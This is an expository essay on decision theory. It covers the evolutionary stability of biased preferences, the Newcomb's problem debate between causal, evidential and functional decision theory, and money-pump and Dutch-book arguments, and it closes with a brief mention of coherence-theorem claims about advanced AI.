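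At s = 0, a marginal change in the firm's own output does not affect its profit. Each extra unit from the rival costs the firm $30, and the rival cuts its output by a third of a unit for each dollar of bias, so the firm's profit rises by $10 per dollar of bias. In some games the rival's response lowers the firm's profit, but a bias in the opposite direction then raises it. The response has no effect on profit only in exceptional cases.

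Even if a biased population does replace profit maximisers, it may earn less than they did. Heifetz and colleagues work through an example much like the quantity game, in which the players overestimate the return to their own output. A number b between −1 and 1 measures how strongly each player's output affects the other's return. If the return starts at 90, the population converges on a bias of

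90b² / (4 + 2b − b²)

The bias is zero when b is zero, because the players then do not affect each other. As b approaches 1, the bias approaches $18, which is what the owners in the previous example chose for their managers. The players then earn close to $648 each, whereas unbiased players would earn close to $900.

The theorem applies only to games in which players can adjust their actions, such as output or price, by small amounts, and in which the equilibrium is not at the edge of the possible choices. It doesn't cover the prisoner's dilemma, where each player has only two options.

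### What others can see

Most of these results also require that other people can observe a player's preferences. If a rival cannot see a firm's bias towards sales, it has no reason to cut back production. A firm with a hidden bias of $3 would produce 31.5 units against a rival producing 30, and earn $897.75 instead of $900. Selection would then favour the profit maximiser. Heifetz and colleagues note that several papers, including a 2007 paper by Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya, show that payoff maximisation is stable when preferences are completely hidden.

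But preferences don't have to be fully visible. In the example with overconfident players, Heifetz and colleagues show that the bias survives when players observe each other's preferences with some error. They can't extend this to games in general, because such errors often create many equilibria with no clear way to choose between them.

According to *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017), Dekel and his co-authors found that a strict Nash equilibrium can become unstable if players sometimes learn exactly what their opponents want, even very rarely. In a strict Nash equilibrium, any player who changed her action alone would lose by it. In the button game, suppose that everyone presses "keep" and earns $20. A few newcomers arrive who press "give" only when they are certain that they are facing another newcomer who is equally certain about them. They earn $30 on those occasions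 and $20 otherwise, so they do better than everyone else.

Unreliable information may not help newcomers. Pardo proves that when signals are almost uninformative, all strict Nash equilibria are stable, however often players receive the signals. Suppose newcomers make up 1% of the population and always recognise each other, but mistake 1% of the keepers for newcomers. Recognising each other earns them an extra ten cents a game on average, but their mistakes cost them about twenty cents, so they earn less than the keepers while they are rare.

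More flexible players can also undermine preferences that would otherwise survive. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains that newcomers can invade a population that plays inefficiently if they act like its members when they meet them but cooperate with one another. Among the firms that earn $648 each, for example, newcomers could produce 36 units against the existing firms but only 22.5 against one another, which would earn them $1,012.50 each in those games. To do this, they must recognise each other and learn two ways of behaving. If that is costly enough, the simpler preferences may survive.

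### Doing better than one's rivals

Spite can succeed even when other players don't expect it. According to Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, a firm with market power may outlast its competitors by giving up some of its own profit to reduce theirs by more.

Suppose the two firms in the quantity game are producing 30 units each, and one raises its output to 45 while the other stays at 30. The price falls, so the first firm's profit drops from $900 to $675 and its rival's drops from $900 to $450. If the market eventually has room for only one firm, and the more profitable one is more likely to survive, the spiteful firm now has a better chance of surviving than its rival.

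In fact, a firm that wants to beat its rival by as much as possible should always produce 45 units. The difference between the two profits is

(q₁ − q₂) × (90 − q₁ − q₂) = (45 − q₂)² − (45 − q₁)²

and the first firm can do no better than make the last term zero, whatever its rival produces. If both firms aim to beat each other, they both produce 45 units and make no profit.

Schaffer's result depends on what a firm needs to survive. If survival depends on a firm's own profit alone, the spiteful firm lowers its chance of surviving by not maximising profit, and it benefits only because its rivals' chances fall further. The argument also doesn't apply to a firm too small to affect the price, since it can't harm its rivals by producing more. Most traders in large asset markets are that small, so the argument doesn't show which of them keep their wealth.

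### Consistency without a taste for money

The players who earn more in these games are usually consistent, so the games do not show that inconsistency pays. The entrepreneur who keeps her promises has a utility function, money minus a penalty for breaking her word. A manager paid partly for sales maximises a weighted sum, and a spiteful firm maximises its lead over its rival. When these players earn more than a money maximiser would have in their place, they do so because other people respond differently to them.

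An inconsistent person might gain in the same way. If a tenant's behaviour fits no ranking, her landlord may return the deposit just to be rid of her. But a consistent tenant could do equally well. For any plan in a game like these, we can define a utility function that gives 1 to outcomes in which the player has carried out the plan and 0 to all others. Following the plan then maximises her expected utility. If other people know what she will do, they have reason to treat her just as they would treat an inconsistent person who behaved the same way.

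This argument makes consistency very easy. Suppose the angry tenant would spend $800 to recover $500, but always buys the cheaper of two identical kettles. These choices contradict each other if she cares only about her bank balance. They fit one ranking only if she also cares whether somebody has got away with cheating her. We could make almost any behaviour look consistent by adding enough such details to the outcomes, so we need some independent reason to add them. One such reason would be that she also pays to punish people who cheat her in other situations, and does so less often as the cost rises.

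Someone who cares only about money can also have a reason to stop maximising it. The owners in Fershtman and Judd's model care only about profit, and for that reason they hire managers to pursue something other than profit. Similarly, if the entrepreneur cared only about money, she should acquire a conscience that lenders would recognise if she could, because it would raise her earnings from nothing to $150. She would then repay the lender, even though keeping the $300 would make her richer.

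## Newcomb's problem and the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument

A money maximiser can earn less than other players because they know what she wants and respond to it. In Newcomb's problem, somebody has already predicted her choice, and two people who both want only money can disagree about which choice will bring more of it.

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Yesterday, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected her to two-box. She knows all this, and she knows that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

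Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and another 1,000 take both, and that the predictor is right about exactly 99% of each group.

| | People who take one box | People who take both |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | $1,000,000 (990 people) | $1,001,000 (10 people) |
| Opaque box empty | $0 (10 people) | $1,000 (990 people) |
| Average | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers earn ninety times as much on average. But among people whose opaque boxes had the same contents, two-boxers always earn $1,000 more.

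### Causal and evidential decision theory

Both sides in the debate tell the agent to maximise an expected utility, but they calculate it with different probabilities. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, gives the two formulas. Write K for each situation the agent might be in, here "the box is full" and "the box is empty". Her choice has no causal effect on which K is true. The evidential expected utility of an act A is

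V(A) = Σ P(K | A) × u(A, K)

where P(K | A) is the probability of K on the supposition that she does A. The causal expected utility is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K)

where P(K) is the probability she gives to K without supposing that she does one thing or the other. Evidential decision theory is the view that she should maximise V, and causal decision theory is the view that she should maximise U. Philosophers call the two camps evidentialists and causalists, and usually assume that the agent's utility is linear in dollars.

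For an evidentialist, one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there, so the two options are worth

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
both boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

and she takes one box. A causalist starts from the probability x that the box is already full. One-boxing is worth 1,000,000x to her and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000x + 1,000. She takes both boxes, whatever x is. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sums up her rule as "Choose the action with the best causal effect."

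The predictor doesn't have to be nearly as good as this. If it is right with probability p, one-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility when

1,000,000p > 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

which means that p must be greater than 50.05%. With a predictor who is right 60% of the time, one-boxers average $600,000 and two-boxers $401,000. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) makes the general point that a predictor need be little better than random if the stakes are high enough.

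The same disagreement can arise without a predictor. In the game with the "keep" and "give" buttons, suppose the two strangers think so much alike that their choices match with probability p. An evidentialist expects 30p dollars from giving and 20 + 30(1 − p) from keeping, so she gives if p is greater than 5/6. A causalist always keeps, because pressing "give" would not make the other player any more likely to press it.

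### The argument from riches

One-boxers have an obvious taunt for two-boxers, which David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), reported from the receiving end: if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich? Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, quotes a careful version from Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'*. In outline, it runs:

1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing.
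2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So causal decision theory commits people to the option that foreseeably does worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. Hardly anyone disputes that taking one box does better on average, so the argument depends on whether that makes it the rational choice.

Wells considers two defences of this move. The first adds the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it maximises expected return. But expected return here means evidential expected utility, so a causalist has no reason to accept the premise. On the second, more promising defence, the wealth of one-boxers needs explaining, and the best explanation is that they choose well.

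Causalists have another explanation. Allan Gibbard and William Harper concluded in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, "irrationality will be richly rewarded". Lewis agreed, arguing that he and his fellow two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there were no millions to be had when they chose. Of the 1,000 two-boxers above, 990 got $1,000, and each of those 990 would have got nothing by taking one box. Each of the 990 successful one-boxers would have got $1,000 more by taking both.

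James Joyce's 1999 retelling of the story makes this reply more vivid. A rich psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank on Monday and offers her a thousand-dollar bill. The previous Friday, he paid a million dollars into her account if he expected her to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected her to accept. Refusing the bill won't raise her balance, whatever it is now.

Wells supports the causal reply with an example about eye colour. An observer looked at each person yesterday and put the million in the opaque box if it judged that the person had blue eyes. Blue-eyed people tend to take one box, and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers become much richer, but nobody would conclude that one-boxing is wise here, since they got better offers because of their eyes. An evidentialist who knows her own eye colour takes both boxes in this example, because her choice gives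 her no new evidence about what the observer saw. Wells argues that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan, one-boxers get better offers because of a property of their brains.

One weakness of the analogy is that people can't choose their eye colour but do choose how many boxes to take, which is all the predictor cares about. For this reason, Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, objects to describing the million as a reward for irrationality, since the predictor rewards a predicted act. Causalists can accept this correction and still insist that the act comes too late to affect the money. Price and Liu (2018), in *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, question that claim. If declining the $1,000 somehow caused the predictor to have filled the box, causalists would also take one box, so their case depends on ruling this out.

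Lewis hoped to show evidentialists that they too could know that a predictor had reserved the riches for people who choose irrationally by their standards, but he found that this was impossible. Suppose a reliable predictor announces that it will leave a million dollars only for those who make the evidentially irrational choice, whichever that is. An agent who believes the announcement associates that choice with a million dollars, so it has the higher evidential expected utility and is evidentially rational, which contradicts the story. An evidentialist can be surprised to miss out on a fortune, but she can never expect, when she chooses, that the other option would have gone with one. Lewis called the debate a standoff.

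### Cases in which evidentialists earn less

Frank Arntzenius tried to break the standoff in 2008 with a series of bets on baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, the agent must bet on one of the teams. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win.

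If an evidentialist is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, so she bets on the Red Sox. If she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2, so she again bets on the Red Sox. The Red Sox lose nine games in ten, so she loses an average of 70 cents a game. Somebody who always backed the Yankees would gain an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius argued that a causalist would back the Yankees, because the news that she will win or lose doesn't by itself tell her which team will win.

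Ahmed and Price objected that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. The second objection is easy to check. Among people who know that they will win, those who bet on the Red Sox get $2 and those who bet on the Yankees get $1. Among those who know that they will lose, the Red Sox bettors lose $1 and the Yankees bettors lose $2. The Red Sox bettors do a dollar better in both groups. They do worse overall only because they learn that they will win before 10% of their games, while the Yankees bettors learn this before 90% of theirs.

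In this defence, evidentialists excuse their low average by comparing people who heard the same news, much as causalists in Newcomb's problem excuse theirs by comparing people whose boxes had the same contents. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, objects that Arif Ahmed can justify his choice of comparison only by assuming that we should judge decisions by their evidential expected utility at the time, which is the view Ahmed wants to support.

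Wells, though a causalist, rejects Arntzenius's argument for a different reason: a causalist who knows herself wouldn't always back the Yankees. Suppose she learns that she will lose. If she expects to bet on the Yankees, she should conclude that the Yankees will lose, and switch to the Red Sox. But if she expects to bet on the Red Sox, she should conclude that the Yankees will win, and switch back.

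### Wells's equal-opportunity case

Wells built a case in which everybody gets the same opportunities. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying looks absurd, because she gets the same box either way.

A predictor has also guessed whether she will pay and set a light accordingly. It turned the light on if the box holds the cheque and it expected her to take the box for free. It turned the light off if the box holds the invoice and it expected her to pay. In the other two cases, it tossed a coin. She can look at the light for free before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

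Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and she pays for the box, the predictor must have expected her to pay. It would then have turned the light off if the box held the invoice, so the box holds the cheque and she gains $3,000. If the light is on and she takes the box for free, the chance that it holds the cheque is only two-thirds. The table gives her evidential expected utility in each case.

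| | Takes the box for free | Pays $3,000 for it |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $2,667 | $3,000 |
| Light off | −$4,000 | −$3,667 |

An evidentialist who looks at the light therefore pays for the box, whatever she sees. She knows this beforehand and wants to avoid it, because people who pay lose $2,000 on average, while people who take the box for free gain $1,000. The light is on 75% of the time for people who take the box for free and 25% of the time for people who pay. Her best plan is to pay the $2,000 fee to avoid seeing the light, then take the box for free, which loses her $1,000 on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average. Wells shows that the result also holds if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

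The coin was fair, so the evidentialist can't complain that she had worse boxes. She might blame her inability to commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replies that causalists can't commit in advance either, yet they still earn more.

Ahmed answered in 2020 that the comparison is unfair in another way. When deciding whether to pay the fee, the evidentialist and the causalist each know that they will later follow their own theory. They therefore have different evidence about the future and don't face the same decision. Weatherson doubts that one-boxers can use this answer. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty, while the one-boxer expects it to be full. If such a difference makes it unfair to compare earnings, the original "Why ain'cha rich?" argument fails as well.

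### Weatherson's coin game

Weatherson also offers a case that doesn't depend on such differences. A player sees the result of a fair coin toss and says "up" or "down". A demon who doesn't see the coin hears what she says and tries to guess how the coin landed. The demon has reliably predicted the player's plan for both heads and tails. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are as follows.

| Coin and choice | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
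|---|---|---|
| Heads, "up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "up". After tails, an evidentialist reasons that if she says "down", the demon has probably foreseen this and will guess tails, which gives her 44. If she says "up", the demon has probably foreseen that she says "up" every time, so it learns nothing from her answer and guesses at random, which gives her 34. She therefore says "down", but this plan lets the demon work out the coin from her answer, so she gets only 40 after heads. She averages 42, while a player who always says "up" gets each of the four "up" payoffs equally often and averages 127.

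Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory recommends "up" after tails because it weighs the possible gain against the possible loss. Saying "up" instead of "down" gets the player 12 more units if the demon expects "up" and 4 fewer if the demon expects "down". Other causalists handle such cases differently, and some would side with the evidentialist, so Weatherson thinks "causal decision theory" now names a family of theories.

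Weatherson doesn't claim that his game refutes evidential decision theory. If we lower the 400 to 50, the player who always says "up" averages only 39.5, and the evidentialist becomes the richer player. Neither player changes her choices, and the number we altered doesn't affect what to say after tails, the only point where they disagree. Weatherson concludes that a higher average in one problem is poor evidence for a theory, because for almost any pair of theories we can find problems that favour each.

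### A causalist who volunteers to lose money

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers at least end up with more than they started with. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a problem in which a causal decision theorist can keep what he has but chooses to make a losing purchase.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each. The buyer can take one of them or neither. The seller has predicted his choice, with 75% accuracy, and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Let p₁ and p₂ be the buyer's probabilities that she expected him to buy the first box or the second, and let p₀ be his probability that she expected him to buy nothing. The first box contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to

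(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀

so at least one box has a probability of 1/2 or more of containing $3. It is worth at least $1.50 to a causalist, and he buys it for $1. But whichever box he buys is empty 75% of the time, so on average he makes

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −$0.25

An evidentialist buys nothing, so loses nothing. Even if the seller's predictions are right only 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3 and still make about five cents a sale.

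The standard causal reply is much less convincing here. When the seller predicts correctly, the other box contains $3, so the buyer could have gained $2 by choosing differently, or kept his dollar by declining. He did have the opportunity to do better. He can say that he didn't know which box was full, but he did know that he would probably regret whichever purchase he made. (In a longer version, he pays 20 cents a day earlier to avoid the offer, which makes his loss certain.)

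A causalist might respond by tossing a coin that the seller can't predict to choose a box. He would then find money at least half the time and profit. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that ordinary causal decision theory never requires him to toss the coin, and that a seller who can see him toss it could empty both boxes when he does. A deterministic computer program would be in a worse position, because a seller with its code could predict it perfectly.

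Other responses change the theory. A buyer who is unsure what probabilities to use could judge each option by the least favourable probabilities he considers reasonable. He would buy neither box, since either might well be empty, but would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where doing so earns $1,000 more whatever the probabilities are. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider their case "devastating" for orthodox causal decision theory, but they allow for this kind of revision. *Frustration and Delay*, by Ahmed, describes another case where a causalist turns down a free $1,000 and foreseeably ends up $1,000 poorer for no gain.

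### Making success the test

If causalists and evidentialists each foreseeably earn less in some cases, one might look for a theory whose followers do well in all of those cases. Greene calls such theories "success-first" and compares the search for them to testing a drug. In a thought experiment, we hold other factors fixed, change one thing and record what happens to the agent's success.

Whether one-boxing or two-boxing earns more depends on what we change. Two-boxing earns $1,000 more if we change only the act and leave the contents of the boxes alone, but methods that recommend one-boxing earn far more if we change the agent's whole method of making decisions before the predictor examines her. Greene thinks this difference explains the dispute better than a disagreement about how to define expected utility. He favours testing methods because he finds it odd to regard an agent's rationality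 as something that holds her back, like false beliefs or bad luck.

Evidential decision theory doesn't pass this test either. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. Once an evidentialist can see what is in them, leaving the $1,000 no longer gives her good news, so she takes both boxes, as a causalist does. The predictor foresees this, so the evidentialist and the causalist both usually find $1,000 and an empty box.

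In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a theory that does better here. An agent who follows it treats her choice as the output of a decision procedure and asks which output would lead to the best results, given that the predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure. She takes one box in the original problem. In the transparent version, suppose the predictor fills the box only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 whether she sees the box full or empty. Leaving the $1,000 is then worth $990,000 on average, so she leaves it.

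Her theory doesn't require her to act on every correlation. Suppose smoking is correlated with lung cancer only because a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Critics of evidential decision theory say it would recommend giving up smoking, because quitting would be evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, though some evidentialists deny that the theory recommends this. But if the lesion doesn't depend on Susan's decision procedure, no output of that procedure can protect her from cancer, so she may as well smoke if she enjoys it. Greene treats smoking in this case and one-boxing in the original Newcomb problem as basic requirements for any success-first theory.

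Earlier theories of this kind relied on plans. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to a plan that was best when she made it, but this doesn't help her if she first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already in front of her. Christopher Meacham's agents follow the strategy they would have bound themselves to before they had any evidence. Greene objects that to find the best such strategy, a causalist would have to estimate, without evidence, whether the prediction had already happened. He finds none of the existing theories entirely satisfactory, though he thinks functional decision theory may solve this last problem.

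One objection is that success can't be the test of rationality because anything can be rewarded. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a forum post, describes a demon that scans people's brains and tortures everyone who is more than minimally rational. Being irrational would be good in that demon's world, but that wouldn't make it rational. Greene answers by excluding tests in which the rewards depend on the agent's theory, just as we don't hold it against a flu treatment if someone poisons all the patients who take it. Newcomb's problem still counts as a test because the predictor responds to what people will do, whatever theory leads them to do it.

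The version with transparent boxes leads to a harder objection. The predictor is wrong 1% of the time, so an agent who always leaves the $1,000 will sometimes do so while looking at an empty box, and go home with nothing. Wells calls this insane and claims that everyone agrees. A defender of functional decision theory can reply that the same policy earns the agent a million dollars the other 99% of the time, although an agent looking at an empty box can see that she isn't in one of those cases.

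### Which earnings to compare

The axioms of expected utility theory can't settle the dispute, because they constrain how an agent ranks lotteries only once she knows what the lotteries are. An evidentialist regards one-boxing as a lottery with a 99% chance of a million dollars. A causalist regards it as a lottery with some chance x of a million, and two-boxing as the same lottery with $1,000 added to each prize. Both can satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence with the utility function U(w) = w.

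They disagree about whose earnings to compare. Schwarz thinks comparisons between agents are relevant only if they face the same choice, and that each theory defines "the same choice" differently. For a causalist like him, two people face the same choice if everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the box. For Ahmed, they must have the same information when they choose. Followers of functional decision theory also compare people who can see different amounts of money in front of them. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxers earn more on the causalist's comparison and one-boxers earn more on the other two. If the boxes are transparent, causalists and evidentialists agree that taking both boxes earns more, but followers of functional decision theory disagree. Schwarz concludes that arguments from riches always beg the question, including those that favour his own side.

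He offers a joke version of the argument, in which the host of a dinner for decision theorists gives causalists a five-star menu and evidentialists a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, but this shows nothing about rationality. An evidentialist would agree about the dinner, since the guests know which menu they have. She would say that Newcomb's problem is different because the agent doesn't know what is in the box, and the agent's choice is the best evidence about it.

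*Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, tries to preserve a link between rationality and money within causal decision theory. Chloe complains that Erica had more money in front of her, and comes to treat creating wealth, rather than the amount someone ends up with, as the sign of rational choice. By that measure, a two-boxer adds $1,000 to what she would otherwise have had, and a one-boxer adds nothing.

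Everyone agrees that an agent who hears of the problem before the predictor examines her should commit herself to taking one box, if she can. A causalist would pay up to $979,000 to do so, because the commitment would cause the predictor to fill that box. If she can't commit herself, she will take both boxes and probably find $1,000.

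## Money pumps and Dutch books: what a guaranteed loss proves

The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's longer story accepts a guaranteed loss even though his preferences satisfy the axioms. Philosophers have more often used guaranteed losses to argue against violating the axioms. In a money pump, a trader exploits someone's inconsistent preferences, while in a Dutch book, a bookmaker exploits their inconsistent probabilities.

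### A money pump at a dollar a trade

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 whose dean has three contracts on his desk:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

When two salaries are close, the academic chooses by title, so she prefers A to B and B to C. But the salaries for A and C differ enough that money matters more to her than title, so she prefers C to A. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A).

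Suppose she would pay $1 to act on each preference. She holds contract A, and the dean charges her $1 to swap it for C, $1 to swap C for B and $1 to swap B for A. (Gustafsson's dean charges $20 a swap.) She ends up with A again and $3 less, and the dean can start over. Because her preferences run in a circle, they give no overall ranking of the contracts for her to have moved down. But she prefers having A and the $3 to having A alone, and she could have kept both by refusing every swap.

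### A Dutch book

Suppose a bettor thinks there is a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it will stay dry. She values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry at the same price. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so she loses 20 cents whatever the weather. If she had thought each outcome only 40% likely, he would have bought both tickets from her for 80 cents, and she would have paid out $1.

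Schwarz states the general theorem for an agent who will buy or sell such tickets at prices equal to her probabilities. A set of these trades can guarantee her a loss if her probabilities break any of three rules: no probability is negative, a certainty has probability 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. If she obeys all three rules, no set of trades can guarantee a loss. By her own probabilities, each trade has an expected gain of zero, and so does any set of trades, whereas a set that lost money whatever happened would have a negative expected gain.

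The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything about the weather, and obeying the rules protects a bettor only from losses of that kind. The person from the earlier example who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS is safe from Dutch books. But she would pay $990 for a ticket that pays $1,000 if HIV is not the cause, and lose it all. The person who gives 99.9% to HIV being the cause and 1% to it not being the cause would pay $1,009 for a pair of $1,000 tickets, one on each answer, and lose $9.

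### What the arguments assume

The dean profits only if the academic wants money, accepts each swap on its merits and doesn't look ahead. She also has to meet a dean who makes these offers.

The payment doesn't have to be in money. Gustafsson needs only something that the agent would rather have more of. For an agent with U(w) = −w, that can't be money, because she would be glad to pay the dean's charges. The Dutch book requires more than a preference for more money, because a bettor's price for a $1 ticket equals her probability only if she is neutral about risk at these stakes. A cautious bettor might pay at most 50 cents for either ticket and sell it for no less than 70 cents. Her probabilities still add up to 120%, but the bookmaker can't profit from them. If she buys both tickets, she pays $1 and gets $1 back, and if she sells both, she makes 40 cents.

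The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 to the assumption that people judge each trade separately. Someone who would pay 60 cents for either ticket need not pay $1.20 for the pair, because once she owns the rain ticket, adding the dry one guarantees her a total payout of one dollar. Similarly, an academic who notices what the dean is doing can refuse the next swap.

Defenders of the Dutch book argument can answer that refusing doesn't remove the inconsistency. The bettor still values the same two tickets at $1.20 separately and at $1 together, and the bookmaker's profit only makes this easier to see. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, which cites Schick as a prominent critic, concludes that the argument is worth more than most of its critics think, but doesn't claim that everyone must accept its conclusion.

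### Looking ahead

According to Arkes and colleagues, Schick argued that real money pumps are highly implausible, as did the philosopher Isaac Levi in a 2002 paper. In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (1993), Skyrms discusses Patrick Maher's related objection that a decision maker will see a Dutch book coming and refuse to bet. Levi's earlier work partly inspired that objection.

Foresight does stop the dean's original scheme. Suppose the academic knows about all three swaps in advance. She can work out that if she held B, she would pay to swap it for A. She would therefore end up with A and $3 less if she accepted the second swap, but with C and only $1 less if she refused it. She prefers C, so she will refuse. The first swap then gets her C for $1, which she prefers to keeping A for nothing, so she makes that swap and no others.

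But the dean can change his offers. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), by Wlodek Rabinowicz, describes a trader who gets the better of a foresighted agent by persisting when she refuses. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, later found a neater scheme. The academic again holds A, and the dean tells her that he will make up to three offers:

1. She can pay $1 to keep A and hear no more offers.
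2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B at no charge.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C at no charge.

She knows that she would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with B. She prefers A to B by more than a dollar, so she pays the $1 to keep A, which she could have kept for nothing by refusing all three offers.

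This scheme also avoids a problem with earlier ones, in which an agent predicting her own later choices may have to assume that she would choose rationally even after making an irrational choice. That is a strange thing to be sure of. In this scheme, every choice she concludes is rational ends the dealing, so the argument doesn't need that assumption.

The dean can make the loss as large as he likes by making more offers before these three. Each is for a contract she prefers to what she would get by refusing, and each costs a penny more than the one after it. With enough offers, the academic pays over $1 million for contract A at the first one. But her preferences would have to stay the same even if she were $1 million poorer, which is hard to believe of someone who earns $5,000 a year.

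### Sticking to a plan

An agent who can stick to a plan has another way to avoid the loss. Edward McClennen's resolute chooser (1990) would decide at the start to refuse all three offers and then do so, keeping A and paying nothing.

Gustafsson considers six accounts of how she might manage this and rejects them all as answers to the money-pump argument. If she still prefers C to A when the dean makes his third offer, refusing it goes against her preference, which Gustafsson considers irrational. If making the plan changed her preferences so that she now prefers A, she has escaped the pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which suggests that something was wrong with them. She might also care about keeping to her plans for its own sake, but Gustafsson thinks that having made a plan does not by itself give her a reason to follow it.

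Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but argues that rationality doesn't require anyone to be resolute. Even if he is right, the academic keeps her dollar if she is stubborn enough to refuse three times. Never trading at all would also protect her, but she would miss the trades that were good for her.

### Meeting the trader

Gustafsson accepts that most people never meet anyone like the dean, but thinks this is irrelevant. He assumes that whether someone is rational can't depend on luck, so if her preferences would force her to choose irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation. He says the argument does not aim to show that non-circular preferences are useful, or that circular ones are likely to do harm.

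This makes the argument stronger as a claim about rationality but removes most of its relevance to wealth. A person whose bank account any fraudster could empty may still die rich if none tries. To estimate what her carelessness costs, we would have to know how many fraudsters there are and how quickly she would notice.

### What follows from the loss

If all the assumptions hold, an agent with inconsistent preferences will, in some possible situation, make a dominated choice, meaning that it will end up worse off, by its own ranking, than if it had followed another available plan. Because this compares only outcomes open to the same agent, it does not show that the agent is poorer than consistent agents.

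Another of Gustafsson's examples shows the difference. Suppose Ann prefers a certain $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, because she doesn't want to risk getting nothing. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, since she might get nothing either way. Together, these preferences violate independence.

Ann holds a lottery ticket with two rounds. She has a two-in-three chance of reaching the second round, where a coin toss decides whether she wins $3 million, so her overall chance of winning is one in three. A trader tells her that if she reaches the second round, he will offer her $1 million in place of the coin toss. She knows she would accept, which would turn her ticket into a two-in-three chance of $1 million. She likes that less than her current ticket, so she pays him $1 now not to make the offer. She could instead have kept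 her dollar and refused the offer when it came.

Now suppose Beth holds the same kind of ticket, always prefers the safer option, and satisfies independence. She pays the trader nothing and takes the $1 million if she reaches the second round. Her expected winnings are about $667,000, while Ann's are $999,999 after paying the trader. Ann has much higher expected wealth, even though her choice is dominated and Beth's is not. Beth does better on typical wealth, because she has a two-in-three chance of $1 million, while Ann will probably win nothing.

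Avoiding money pumps doesn't make anyone rich either. An academic who refuses all of the dean's offers ends up with exactly what she had before.

Even consistent agents sometimes give up a certain gain. Suppose a trader offers an agent one dollar after another, without end. The agent may stop at any point and keep the money, but if she never stops, she must return it all and pay a fee. Whenever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. Gustafsson therefore bases his argument on the narrower principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. He does not treat giving up a sure gain as a sign of irrationality.

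### The dispute over coherence theorems

Some writers draw much bolder conclusions. The forum post *Money pumping* claims that only people who violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are vulnerable to money pumps, and that using other decision theories is therefore "bad for your wealth".

Researchers who worry about advanced AI have made similar claims about machines. In 2007, Stephen Omohundro argued that a system must maximise expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for no benefit. Later writers said that a family of "coherence theorems" showed this. They reasoned that a sufficiently capable AI would not waste resources, so it would maximise expected utility.

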